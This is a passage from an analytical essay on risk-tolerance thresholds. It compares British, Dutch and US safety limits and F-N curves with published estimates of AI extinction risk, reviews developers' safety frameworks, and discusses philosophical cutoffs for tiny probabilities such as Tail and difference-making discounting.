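| Aviation, for each possible failure | 1 in 1 billion per flight hour | 1 in 330,000 per aircraft |
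| US workplace cancer risk | 1 in 1,000 per working life | 1 in 45,000 |
| UK, unacceptable for the public above this | 1 in 10,000 per year | 1 in 10,000 |
| UK, unacceptable for workers above this | 1 in 1,000 per year | 1 in 1,000 |

The American cutoff of one in a million covers a 70-year lifetime and the British one covers a single year, so the American cutoff is 70 times stricter. Borel's cutoff of one in a million covers a single day, so it is 365 times looser than the British one.

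### Accidents that kill many people at once

A limit on individual risk doesn't reflect how many people die together. Two plants might each have a thousand neighbours. On average, one kills a single neighbour every twenty years, and the other kills all of them at once every 20,000 years. A neighbour of either plant has the same 1 in 20,000 chance of being killed by it in a given year. Engineers distinguish such cases with F-N curves, which plot the yearly frequency (F) of accidents that kill N or more people against N.

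To draw the curve for a chemical plant, an analyst first lists its possible accidents. These might be a leak that kills 2 people once in 500 years, a fire that kills 20 once in 5,000 years, and a toxic cloud that kills 100 once in 50,000 years. For each number of deaths, F is the sum of the frequencies of all the accidents that kill at least that many. Only the cloud kills 100 or more, so F for 100 deaths is 1/50,000. The fire and the cloud both kill 20 or more, so F for 20 deaths is 1/5,000 + 1/50,000, or about 1 in 4,500. Adding the leak gives about 1 in 450 for 2 deaths. The analyst then plots these points on a graph in which each step along either axis multiplies by ten, and checks whether any of them lies above the regulator's limit.

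HSE fixed one point on the British limit by treating an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. The figure comes from Canvey Island, a cluster of industrial sites on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to nearby residents, and after improvements ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. HSE cautions that the figure may not suit other disasters, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

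HSE's guidance for major industrial sites extended this point into a line on which F falls in proportion to N. The Dutch government used a stricter line, on which F falls with the square of N:

UK: F = 0.01/N

Netherlands: F = 0.001/N²

| Deaths | Plant in the example | UK limit | Dutch limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 1 in 450 | 1 in 200 | None below 10 deaths |
| 20 or more | 1 in 4,500 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 400,000 |
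| 100 or more | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |

The plant meets the UK limit at every death toll but exceeds the Dutch limit, by a factor of 88 at 20 deaths and 200 at 100 deaths. When the number of deaths rises tenfold, the UK limit requires accidents to be ten times rarer, and the Dutch limit requires them to be a hundred times rarer. So at a plant exactly on the UK limit, accidents that kill 100 to 1,000 people cause as many deaths in the long run as those that kill 10 to 100. The Dutch limit allows the larger accidents to cause only a tenth as many deaths as the smaller ones.

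The usual argument for the extra strictness is that a disaster does harm beyond the deaths. HSE lists public outcry, political reaction and loss of confidence in the regulator. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* connects public reaction to a major disaster with a collective sense of fairness. A disaster can also destroy a community that would have survived the same number of separate deaths. But each victim loses just as much in a small accident, and money spent on making large accidents especially rare might have saved more people elsewhere. HSE became less sure about giving extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once. In its guidance, it reported that researchers had recently questioned the practice, and it told inspectors to rely on the expected number of deaths.

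Neither line has worked as a strict limit. The Dutch government came to treat its line as a reference value that local authorities had to take into account. In Britain, HSE estimated in the 2000s that about 50 of some 1,400 major hazard sites exceeded the limit, and its policy was not to force companies to reduce a risk when the only concern was that many people could die in one accident.

### Objections to de minimis rules

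F-N curves take into account the number of people around one site, whereas a limit on each person's cancer risk ignores how many people are exposed. Suppose a pesticide gives everyone exposed to it a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal cancer. An exposed town of 10,000 people has a 1% chance of a single death, and may call that negligible if it considers only itself. If a thousand such towns do the same, about ten people will die.

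Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that regulators face a dilemma in applying a cutoff. If they apply it locally, they can end up ignoring a death that is practically certain. If they apply it to everyone, they must also consider future generations and all the other chemicals people will be exposed to, which requires information nobody has and creates more work, when the cutoff was meant to reduce it. Aven and Seif replied that the de minimis principle is still meaningful and useful in practice, and Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) answered them in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* Regulators partly avoid the dilemma by considering both the risk to an individual and the expected number of cases in the population. For some sources of benzene, the EPA tolerated a risk of 1 in 1,000 for the most exposed person because the expected number of cancers in the whole population was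 insignificant.

The philosopher Martin Peterson, whose arguments Lundgren and Stefánsson report, objects to simply naming a number as the cutoff because he finds any exact number arbitrary, a difficulty Nicolaus Bernoulli had already admitted. He also objects to ignoring any harm that science could never detect, using Sven Ove Hansson's example of three substances that each kill 5 in every 1,000 people exposed. The first causes a disease that otherwise hardly exists, so doctors can identify every victim. The second raises deaths from a more common disease from 10 to 15 per 1,000, and the third from 100 to 105, which looks like ordinary variation. Only the third substance's victims go unnoticed, though it is as dangerous as the other two.

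The remaining proposal uses natural exposure as the standard. Weinberg, who developed it with Howard Adler in 1978, argued that people needn't worry about man-made exposure to something like radiation if it is small compared with the natural exposure that living things have presumably adapted to. Peterson replies that some natural risks are serious, such as that from radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, and that some man-made risks have no natural counterpart. He concludes that a cutoff exists but is vague. He considers a lifetime risk of 1 in a trillion clearly negligible, while 1 in a million may be borderline. Lundgren and Stefánsson object that even 1 in a trillion wouldn't be negligible if the world held 10²⁰ people, since 100 million of them would be expected to die.

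Matthew Adler's criticism is more practical. He finds that most defenders of these rules write as if regulators had unlimited time and always applied rules correctly, and he argues that such regulators would have little use for a cutoff. Real regulators might use one to save effort, but nobody has worked out which cutoffs save enough effort to justify the mistakes they cause. Adler also doubts that a fixed number would make officials easier to hold to account, because someone first has to estimate the risk, and that estimate is often open to dispute.

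*Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* gives an example of how ignoring tiny risks can lead to a mistake. Two paints for a playground are identical except that one adds a tiny risk of cancer. An analyst who ignores tiny risks has to rank them as equally safe. The British rule gives a better answer, because choosing the safer paint is reasonably practicable if it costs no more.

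### Judging a chance of ending humanity

In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project, asked whether the heat of an explosion could make the nitrogen in the air fuse and set the atmosphere alight. His colleague Hans Bethe calculated that this was extremely unlikely. The novelist Pearl Buck later interviewed Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. She reported in 1959 that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

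There are good reasons to doubt the second half of this story. Buck wrote fourteen years after the Trinity test of July 1945, and Bethe denied that there had ever been a real chance of disaster. Teller and two colleagues gave no probability in their 1946 technical report. They argued that burning air would lose energy faster than fusion could supply it, but they also recommended further work. The three-in-a-million figure is better evidence of what Compton thought acceptable than of what anyone calculated. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of that size meant roughly 7,000 expected deaths, not counting anyone born later.

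A similar question arose in 1999 over the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator on Long Island. One fear was that it might create a "strangelet", a lump of hypothetical matter that would convert everything it touched into more of itself. The laboratory's director asked a group of physicists to review the danger. They gave theoretical reasons to rule out a catastrophe, and pointed out that cosmic rays had been striking the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. A separate group at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, used astronomical evidence to put the probability of disaster below 1 in 50 million, and considered this reassuring.

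Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, disagreed in a paper published in 2004. He multiplied 1 in 50 million by the world's six billion people and got 120 expected deaths. Few people would approve an experiment on the grounds that it would kill no more than 120 people on average. Kent then compared the bound with official policy on radiation. Even someone very tolerant of risk, who gave no weight to future generations, would have to keep the chance of catastrophe below about 10⁻¹⁵ per year to be consistent with that policy. Allowing for future generations could make the limit far lower. (Borel's terrestrial cutoff is also 10⁻¹⁵.)

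The 1 in 50 million figure was an upper bound, so the real risk could have been much smaller, or zero. Kent objected to the claim that the bound was reassuring enough by itself, and left open whether the theoretical arguments were sound. CERN later reviewed the safety of its Large Hadron Collider and found no danger, but it never stated what probability of disaster would have been too high.

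## Would AI catastrophe meet regulators' limits?

The British safety regulator would class the risk of human extinction from AI as "broadly acceptable" only if it were below about 0.01% per century. Every group of forecasters who answered in percentages gave a higher figure. The regulator's upper limit is equivalent to about 1% per century, and estimates fall on both sides of it. Limits on accidents that kill many people at once are far stricter, and a 0.1% chance of extinction per century exceeds them by a factor of millions. Neither AI developers' safety policies nor the main laws on AI set a limit of this kind.

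### The risk to each person

Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's chance of dying from it equals the chance that it happens. A 0.1% chance per century therefore gives each person a risk of about 1 in 100,000 per year. For members of the public, HSE would place that in its middle band, between the broadly acceptable level of 1 in a million and the limit of 1 in 10,000. A 5% chance per century comes to

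1 − 0.95^(1/100) ≈ 0.0005, or about 1 in 2,000 per year

which is five times the limit.

The next table spreads each estimate evenly over the years it covers and treats every catastrophe as if it killed everyone.

| Estimate | Chance | Yearly risk to each person | UK band for the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, asked for odds: extinction by 2100 | 1 in 30 million | 1 in 2.3 billion | Broadly acceptable |
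| Thorstad: existential catastrophe by 2070 | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 250 million | Broadly acceptable |
| Greaves and MacAskill: a century, assumed | 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 | Middle |
| Sceptics: extinction or collapse by 2100 | 0.12% | 1 in 64,000 | Middle |
| Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 1 in 20,500 | Middle |
| AI experts: extinction by 2100 | 3% | 1 in 2,600 | Unacceptable |
| Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 | 10% | 1 in 950 | Unacceptable |
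| Concerned group: extinction or collapse by 2100 | 20% | 1 in 345 | Unacceptable |

Ord's estimate would exceed even the looser limit for workers, 1 in 1,000. Estimates of that size are now common in public debate. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports figures of 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher. The stricter limit is the right one for AI because developers impose the risk on the public. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, also objects that the public has not consented to the risk. *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reports his accusation that technology executives are playing Russian roulette.

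The table overstates the risk of death where an estimate includes outcomes that people could survive, as Ord's does. But the risk from a smaller catastrophe can also exceed the limit. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 expert panel estimates a 10% chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progress is rapid. That averages about 1 in 700 a year, so each person's chance of dying is at least 1 in 7,000 a year. If progress is slow, the same calculation gives 1 in 37,000, which is in the middle band.

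Averages also hide how the risk changes over time. The superforecasters' estimate of extinction by 2030 works out at 1 in 8 million per year, which is broadly acceptable. Between 2050 and 2100, their estimates imply about 1 in 14,000 per year, not far below the limit. A regulator who checked only the current year's risk would notice the problem late, possibly too late to change course.

HSE normally applies its limits to one employer or one site, but a limit for AI has to cover the whole industry, because limiting each developer separately would be too lenient. Suppose five developers each contributed a fifth of a 5% risk per century. Each would add about 1 in 10,000 per year, which is almost exactly the limit, while everyone would face a total risk five times as high.

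A risk in the middle band must still be properly assessed, reviewed from time to time, and made as low as reasonably practicable. For Britain's 69 million people, a risk of 1 in 100,000 per year means about 690 expected deaths a year. At the £1.65 million per death that HSE used in 2008, removing that risk would be worth about £1.1 billion a year to Britain alone. Developers might have to spend several times that amount before the cost became grossly disproportionate.

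American limits are stricter. A 0.1% chance per century comes to about 1 in 1,400 over a 70-year lifetime, which is seven times the level above which the Environmental Protection Agency almost always regulates a cause of cancer. The yearly risk is 20 times the US safety goal for accidental deaths near a nuclear reactor.

### The risk of killing everyone at once

F-N curves, unlike limits on individual risk, take account of how many people die together. Extending the British and Dutch limits for a single site to 8 billion deaths gives

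UK: 0.01 ÷ (8 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.25 × 10⁻¹² per year

Netherlands: 0.001 ÷ (8 × 10⁹)² ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻²³ per year

The British figure is 1 in 800 billion, and a 0.1% chance of extinction per century is 8 million times higher. Even the public's estimate of 1 in 30 million, the lowest in the table, is over 300 times too high. The Danish EPA's *Environmental Project No. 1269* (2009) finds that European practice had converged on the same starting point and slope as the Dutch line.

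But nobody drew these lines for anything like extinction. The British one is based on a judgement about accidents that kill 50 people, and extinction would kill 8 billion, 160 million times as many. Burnup and Smith, two safety consultants, note that HSE defines its limits for individual risk clearly but offers only guidance on accidents with many victims. Some lines also stop at a certain probability or number of deaths. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, an engineering textbook, defines a limit line by its starting point, its slope and this end point.

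The British line allows extinction to cause 0.01 expected deaths per year, or one per century. That may be sensible for the worst accident at one chemical works, but AI is a worldwide technology. A more generous limit would allow AI as much risk as all the world's major hazard sites together. Britain had about 1,400 of these sites for 60 million people, and the same rate worldwide would mean roughly 190,000. Multiplying the limit by that number raises it to about 1 in 4 million per year. A 0.1% chance of extinction per century exceeds even this looser limit by a factor of about 40. Extending the Dutch line is less informative because its limit falls with the square of the number of deaths, so the result depends almost entirely on that slope.

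Aviation shows why the number of deaths matters. A 0.1% chance of AI catastrophe per century is about 1.1 in a billion per hour, nearly the same as the limit for each catastrophic failure in an airliner. AI at that level of risk would still be far more dangerous than an aircraft part, because an airliner carries only a few hundred people and an AI catastrophe could kill many more.

### Numerical limits proposed for AI

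Russell has suggested a limit specifically for extinction. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes his December 2025 testimony in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Russell said the risk humanity would accept as reasonable was "closer to 1 in 100 million per year". He compared this with the background risk from an asteroid large enough to devastate the planet, which is between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion per year.

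He reaches the same range with a different argument in an interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025). If people accept a 1 in 10 million chance per year of a nuclear meltdown, he argues, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. He concludes that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". That multiple is correct for a 10% risk spread over a century. If the same risk were spread over ten years, the multiple would be about ten times larger.

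The comparison with a meltdown is loose, because Russell would require extinction to be only 10 to 100 times less likely, though it would kill far more than 100 times as many people. If a meltdown killed 10,000 people, a limit proportional to deaths would require extinction to be 800,000 times less likely. A limit based on the asteroid risk is easier to defend, since it would keep AI from adding more risk than asteroids already pose. Still, nobody chose the asteroid risk, and living with it doesn't prove that people would agree to double it.

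The next table compares Russell's range with the other limits, including the one Adrian Kent derived from radiation policy during the debate over particle colliders.

| Limit | Chance of extinction per year | Expected deaths per year at the limit | A 0.1% chance per century, as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, unacceptable for the public above this | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 0.1 |
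| UK, broadly acceptable below this | 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | 10 |
| Russell | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion | 80 to 8 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| UK F-N line, extended | 1 in 800 billion | 0.01 | 8 million |
| Kent | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 0.000008 | 10 billion |
| Dutch F-N line, extended | 1 in 6 × 10²² | About 10⁻¹³ | 6 × 10¹⁷ |

The limit on individual risk in the first row works badly for extinction because it would allow a danger that causes 800,000 expected deaths a year.

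Russell told NDTV that he wants governments to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence. Campos and colleagues call such a level a risk tolerance and explain how a developer could use one. They say it should ideally combine probability and severity, such as a maximum chance per year of a certain amount of damage. Until that is practical, they would accept a probability for a scenario described in words, such as no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

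The developer then needs to model how the harm could happen, to work out which test results would signal danger and how well the safeguards must perform. Suppose the tolerance is a 1% chance of harm per year, and an AI model that passes a certain hacking test would create a 5% chance without safeguards. The safeguards must then cut the risk by at least 80%, because 5% × 0.2 = 1%. If they can cut it only by half, the developer has to restrict the model's abilities or withhold it.

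Campos and colleagues argue that developers already have a risk tolerance, because choosing safeguards means accepting whatever risk remains. If developers don't state that tolerance as a number, outsiders can't tell how much risk they are accepting, and the amount can grow with each new model. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the number through a democratic process, and developers should publish their own until then.

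### What developers and lawmakers use instead

Developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. One of OpenAI's is met if, for several months, AI cuts the time needed to develop a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts such thresholds with the numerical limits used in aviation and nuclear power. A model's abilities show that a harm is possible, but the likelihood of the harm also depends on who wants to cause it and how well the targets can defend themselves. A threshold that leaves out these factors gives little guidance on how strong the safeguards should be.

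*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve developers on 65 criteria. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic had the highest at 34%. None of the developers stated a risk tolerance that combined probability with severity, or described a process for choosing one. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but didn't make clear what chance of this it would accept. xAI gave a figure of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from misuse, but no tolerance for losing control of an AI. Google DeepMind said that its thresholds for misaligned AI were exploratory and had no explicit criteria for accepting risk.

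The researchers did this work at SaferAI, which also produced the framework by Campos and colleagues, so they scored developers against their own organisation's standard. They also judged documents rather than conduct. These are reasons for caution about the scores, but the absence of probabilities from the documents in 2025 does not depend on how they were scored.

Stating a limit makes it easier to notice when someone weakens it. xAI's draft policy contained specific capability thresholds, but the company left them out of the final version in August 2025. Its Grok 4 model, released in July, had exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability.

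Many developers also measure marginal risk, meaning how much risk a model adds to a baseline such as their previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can then rise unnoticed. If a test allows each model to be 10% riskier than the one before, ten successors can all pass, and the tenth can be 2.6 times as risky as the original.

Governments have left many decisions about AI risk limits to the companies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable. The terms, quoted in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), let a company define that point by a model's abilities instead of by an estimate of risk. The paper also quotes a December 2024 draft of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which asked developers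 to say when they would stop because they couldn't keep a risk below "an unacceptable level".

Under the Code, developers should also model and estimate the largest risks using "state of the art" methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Code doesn't define these methods and that experts don't agree on what they are. California's law, SB 53, is more specific about severity. It requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks, defined as those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. HSE's limit for industrial sites also starts from 50 deaths but, unlike the Californian definition, includes a maximum frequency.

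### Whether anyone can measure the risk

Engineers can estimate a reactor's risk because they know its parts. They start from an accident, such as damage to the core, and work backwards through the combinations of broken equipment and human error that could cause it. If a pump fails once in 100 attempts and so does an independent backup, they fail together once in 10,000. Jackson and colleagues trace this method to a 1975 US study of reactor safety, the first to use it on a large scale. The method requires a fairly complete list, made in advance, of the ways a system can fail. Nobody has such a list for a general-purpose AI, whose abilities change quickly and whose effects depend on how people use it.

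Russell accepts much of this. When asked whether there was a reliable way to estimate the probability of extinction, he said it was very difficult, partly because people don't understand how the systems work. Raman and colleagues add that estimates for rare and novel disasters may produce a very wide range instead of a clear cutoff, which helps explain why developers rely on measures of what their systems can do instead.

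One reply is to estimate the risk scenario by scenario. For cyberattacks, Jackson and colleagues start from past data on how many attackers there are, how often they attack, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage follows. Experts then judge how much an AI with a given test score would change each number, and a computer simulation combines their answers into a range of possible yearly damage. This method is promising for cyberattacks, where records exist, but much less helpful for extinction, because experts struggle to make informed judgements without data, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge.

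The sceptics' 0.12% and the concerned group's 20% correspond to yearly risks of 1 in 64,000 and 1 in 345. The limit of 1 in 10,000 lies between them, so the risk is unacceptable on the concerned group's estimate but not on the sceptics'. Despite this difference, both estimates are well above 1 in a million, the level at which a risk becomes broadly acceptable. The sceptics' estimate would have to be about 16 times too high for the risk to fall to that level. An error that large is possible, since the public's median estimate fell by a factor of 600,000 when researchers changed the format of the question, but anyone claiming such an error would need to give a reason.

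HSE also demands stricter precautions as uncertainty grows, especially if the harm could be irreversible or affect future generations. Under this approach, a developer's claim that nobody can measure the risk is a reason for more caution.

Khlaaf and Myers West object for a different reason. They regard existential risk from AI as speculative, and argue that AI companies and safety organisations have used it, together with talk of an arms race, to take over decisions about acceptable risk that belong to democratic bodies. They want military AI to meet the limits that already apply to other dangerous systems. If they are right, the estimates in the first table are a poor basis for regulation. But their argument is also a reason not to let developers choose their own limits, and on that point they agree with Campos and colleagues.

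### Weighing the benefits

AI might also save lives, and a limit that ignored this could do more harm than good. HSE makes a similar point about electricity, which kills some people every year but saves many more by powering homes and life-support machines. The average yearly risk of dying is about 1 in 100. If AI cut that by a thousandth of its current level, perhaps through better medicine, each person's risk would fall by 1 in 100,000, enough to offset a 0.1% chance of extinction per century. Offsetting a 5% chance would take a cut of about a twentieth, and it isn't absurd to hope that AI could achieve either reduction.

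These calculations leave out everyone who would never be born if humanity died out. They also compare having AI with having none, when the usual choice is between developing it with more or fewer precautions. Suppose AI will eventually cut death rates by a twentieth, and a safety measure delays this by a year. Each person then loses about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being saved. Even counting only people alive today, the measure is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.05 percentage points.

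HSE doesn't weigh benefits when a risk exceeds its upper limit, because it bases that limit on the idea that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. The limit will seem arbitrary to people who reject such rights, but those who accept them will find it hard to justify a 5% risk by pointing to medical progress, since many of the people exposed never agreed to the exchange.

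Ziosi and colleagues doubt that cost-benefit analysis suits AI, because uncertainty is high and many harms are hard to put a price on. They mention an alternative from climate planning, in which planners test each option against many possible futures and look for one that does acceptably in most of them. Its suitability for AI is largely untested. Some developers, including Meta and Anthropic, refer in their own policies to weighing risks against benefits, although they profit from going ahead and the public bears most of the risk.

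HSE allows an activity to continue above the limit for exceptional reasons, and it recognises that people may tolerate different risks in peace and in war. A developer who believes a hostile country would otherwise build the same system first might claim such an exception. But at Canvey Island, ministers, not the companies that owned the plants, decided whether the danger was tolerable.

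## Should a cutoff apply to the catastrophe or to the difference an action makes?

Imagine that God will flip a fair coin at the end of time. If it lands heads, everyone goes to heaven, and if tails, everyone goes to hell. A stranger in a dark alley offers to make the coin land heads if you give him your wallet. You think there is a 1 in a bajillion chance that he is telling the truth, but he points out that the coin will decide the fate of 10 bajillion people. You say this sounds like Pascal's mugging. He answers that it can't be, because the chance of hell is 50%.

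Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, uses this story against the common defence that AI safety work can't be a Pascal's mugging because AI catastrophe is fairly likely. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of such a catastrophe.) In the story, hell is as likely as not, yet few people would hand over the wallet. Thornley argues that the offer is a mugging because accepting it has only a tiny probability of changing where everyone ends up.

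He doesn't conclude that AI safety is a mugging, because he thinks the outcome is still open and almost anyone is within about four degrees of separation of a president or the head of an AI company. Being that close to a leader is weaker evidence of influence than it sounds, because if reaching the leader takes four acts of persuasion and each succeeds 1 time in 100, the message gets through 1 time in 100 million.

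The distinction matters most for individuals. A government can often greatly reduce a danger that one citizen can barely affect, so a high probability of catastrophe is a much stronger reply to the charge of Pascal's mugging when the question is what a government should do.

### Cutoffs that apply to outcomes

Naive Discounting has a second fault, besides depending on how finely one divides up the outcomes. It treats a tiny chance of saving a life as no better than certainly saving nobody, even though the first option can't turn out worse and might turn out better.

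Kosonen considers Tail Discounting more plausible. It works in three steps:

1. List an option's possible outcomes from worst to best.
2. Starting from the worst, remove outcomes until their total probability equals the cutoff. Then do the same from the best. If an outcome lies across the boundary, remove only part of its probability.
3. Rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and take the expected value.

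If two options come out equal, ordinary expected value breaks the tie. Splitting an outcome into smaller ones makes no difference, because the order from worst to best stays the same.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the future is worse than extinction, a 0.01% chance of extinction soon, and an 89.99% chance of something better than extinction. With a cutoff of 0.1%, Naive Discounting removes extinction from consideration. Tail Discounting removes 0.1 percentage points of probability from the bad futures and 0.1 from the good ones, but keeps extinction because it ranks between them.

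Kosonen thinks human and animal suffering might already make the world worse than nothing, and might continue to do so, but that life might instead already be good on balance, or technology might make it so. Neither possibility is very unlikely on this view, so extinction isn't at either extreme, and someone who uses Tail Discounting should take it into account however improbable it is.

Her argument depends on the chance of a future worse than extinction. If that chance were only 0.05% in the example, those futures and extinction would have a total probability of 0.06%, and Tail Discounting would remove them all. Oddly, an optimist could then ignore a small risk of extinction that a pessimist had to take seriously, even though the optimist expects to lose more from it. But this can happen only when the risk of extinction is below the cutoff, and most published estimates for AI exceed all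 but the highest cutoffs.

Tail Discounting also gives full weight to tiny changes in a risk. If extinction is in the middle of the range, lowering its probability by 1 in 10 billion raises the expected value by slightly more than it would without a cutoff, because of the rescaling.

For the same reason, neither view justifies refusing Thornley's stranger. Your wallet changes the outcome only if he is honest and the coin would otherwise have landed tails, so paying raises the chance of heaven by half of 1 in a bajillion. With 10 bajillion people, you can expect to save five of them from hell. Heaven and hell are both above the cutoff, because each has a probability of about 50% whether or not you pay. Tail Discounting removes the same small amount from each end in both cases, so the benefit of paying remains. A cutoff on outcomes does justify refusing Bostrom's mugger, because the reward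 he promises is extremely improbable.

Kosonen anticipates the complaint that Tail Discounting misses the point of ignoring small probabilities, and she mentions a variant called Baseline Tail Discounting. For each way the world might be, you work out how much better or worse an option is than doing nothing. You then order these differences from the largest loss to the largest gain and remove both ends. This lets you refuse the stranger, but it may also lead you to ignore an action's small chance of preventing extinction.

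### Cutoffs that apply to differences

Difference-making discounting does this more directly. In Kosonen's version, Baseline State Discounting, you compare each option separately with doing nothing. You divide the possibilities according to whether the option changes the outcome, drop any group whose probability is below the cutoff, and take the expected value of what remains.

Kosonen's example is Shivani, a donor with $10,000. Giving it to a charity that distributes mosquito nets against malaria would save about two lives. Spending it on AI safety would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next hundred years by an estimated 1 in 10 billion (10⁻¹⁰). That estimate depends on what larger sums could achieve. Kosonen assumes a low overall risk of such a catastrophe, 1 in 1,000.

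| | Catastrophe whatever Shivani does | Her donation prevents it | No catastrophe whatever she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | About 0.001 | 10⁻¹⁰ | About 0.999 |
| She gives to AI safety | Catastrophe | No catastrophe | No catastrophe |
| She does nothing | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | No catastrophe |

With any cutoff above 1 in 10 billion, Shivani ignores the middle column. In every remaining case, giving to AI safety has the same result as doing nothing, while the malaria charity certainly saves two lives. She should therefore choose the malaria charity, however many lives are at stake. Without a cutoff, AI safety would be the better choice if more than 20 billion present and future lives were at stake, since 10⁻¹⁰ × 20 billion = 2.

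Shivani would also drop the same column if the probability of catastrophe were 20% instead of 0.1%, as long as her donation still lowered it by 1 in 10 billion. She can therefore accept the highest published estimates of AI catastrophe and still give to the malaria charity. In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen calls this the strongest of the arguments from small probabilities that she considers, and accepts that many people's chance of making a difference may well be below a reasonable cutoff.

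The table leaves out the possibility that a donation makes things worse, perhaps by funding research that speeds up the development of dangerous systems. If that also has a probability of 1 in 10 billion, Shivani will ignore it too. An engineer using the same cutoff will ignore the risk from their work on an unsafe AI system if it raises the probability of catastrophe by the same amount. Anyone who uses the argument to excuse people from preventing a catastrophe must also excuse people whose small contributions help cause one.

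*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes wanting the world to be better from wanting to make a difference to it oneself. In one example, Jon can help after a landslide. If the landslide is severe, he will save six people and 14 will still die. If it is mild, he will save two and one will still die. Someone who wants to make the biggest possible difference would hope for a severe landslide, which can't be a benevolent wish.

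Greaves and colleagues mainly criticize people who give to safer causes because they dislike the risk of making no difference. Shivani's rule is slightly different, since she ignores small chances but doesn't mind taking a large risk. Like those donors, though, she judges each option by how much it changes things compared with doing nothing. If she cares only about how the world goes, it is hard to see why the probability that her own donation is decisive should matter more to her than the probability of catastrophe. Greaves and colleagues don't claim that caring about one's own difference is always wrong, only that it isn't benevolence.

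### Dividing up the possibilities

Shivani's table has a middle column only because Kosonen grouped together every way in which the donation could prevent a catastrophe. Dividing these into smaller groups could put every group below the cutoff, just as dividing outcomes can. Kosonen thinks the only options that aren't arbitrary are to treat each possibility separately or to group possibilities whose results are equally good.

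Grouping outcomes by value can lead people to ignore large effects. Suppose a treaty has a 10% chance of preventing an AI catastrophe, and the catastrophe it prevents could be any of a million equally likely ones, each slightly better or worse than the others. The chance of preventing any particular one is 1 in 10 million. A government with a cutoff of one in a million would ignore every one of these chances and conclude that the treaty was useless.

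It can also lead people to choose an option that is never better than the alternative and sometimes worse. Kosonen illustrates this with two space programmes. Humanity will survive for another billion years on Earth if nobody does anything. Each programme might extend that, at the same small cost, depending on which of four events happens:

| Event | Probability | Do nothing | Programme 1 | Programme 2 |
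|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 1 billion years | 2 billion | 2 billion |
| B | 1% | 1 billion years | 5 billion | 2 billion |
| C | 1% | 1 billion years | 5 billion | 5 billion |
| D | 95% | 1 billion years | 1 billion | 1 billion |

Programme 1 is better if event B happens, and otherwise the two are equally good. But suppose that the cutoff is just above 2%. Programme 1 has a 2% chance of giving humanity five billion years, which is below the cutoff. Dropping that possibility, rescaling and ignoring the cost gives

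(0.03 × 2 + 0.95 × 1) ÷ 0.98 ≈ 1.03 billion years

Programme 2 has only a 1% chance of five billion years, which is also below the cutoff. But it has a 4% chance of two billion years, so its value is

(0.04 × 2 + 0.95 × 1) ÷ 0.99 ≈ 1.04 billion years

Programme 2 therefore ranks higher. This is a mistake, and it arises because event B counts for Programme 2 but not for Programme 1. Under Programme 2, event B leads to two billion years and belongs to a group that is probable enough to count. Under Programme 1 it leads to five billion years, and this better result puts it in a group that is too improbable to count.

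Kosonen admits that a cutoff of 2% is implausibly high, but the problem doesn't depend on that figure. If you divide the cutoff and the probabilities of events A, B and C by 10,000, Programme 2 still wins.

One could avoid this by comparing the options directly with each other instead of comparing each with doing nothing. But Kosonen shows that this can produce circular preferences. Suppose that AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the cutoff is 2%, and Shivani can choose between three charities:

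- The malaria charity saves two lives.
- The AI charity lowers the chance of catastrophe to 3%.
- The mixed charity lowers the chance of catastrophe to 4% and saves one life.

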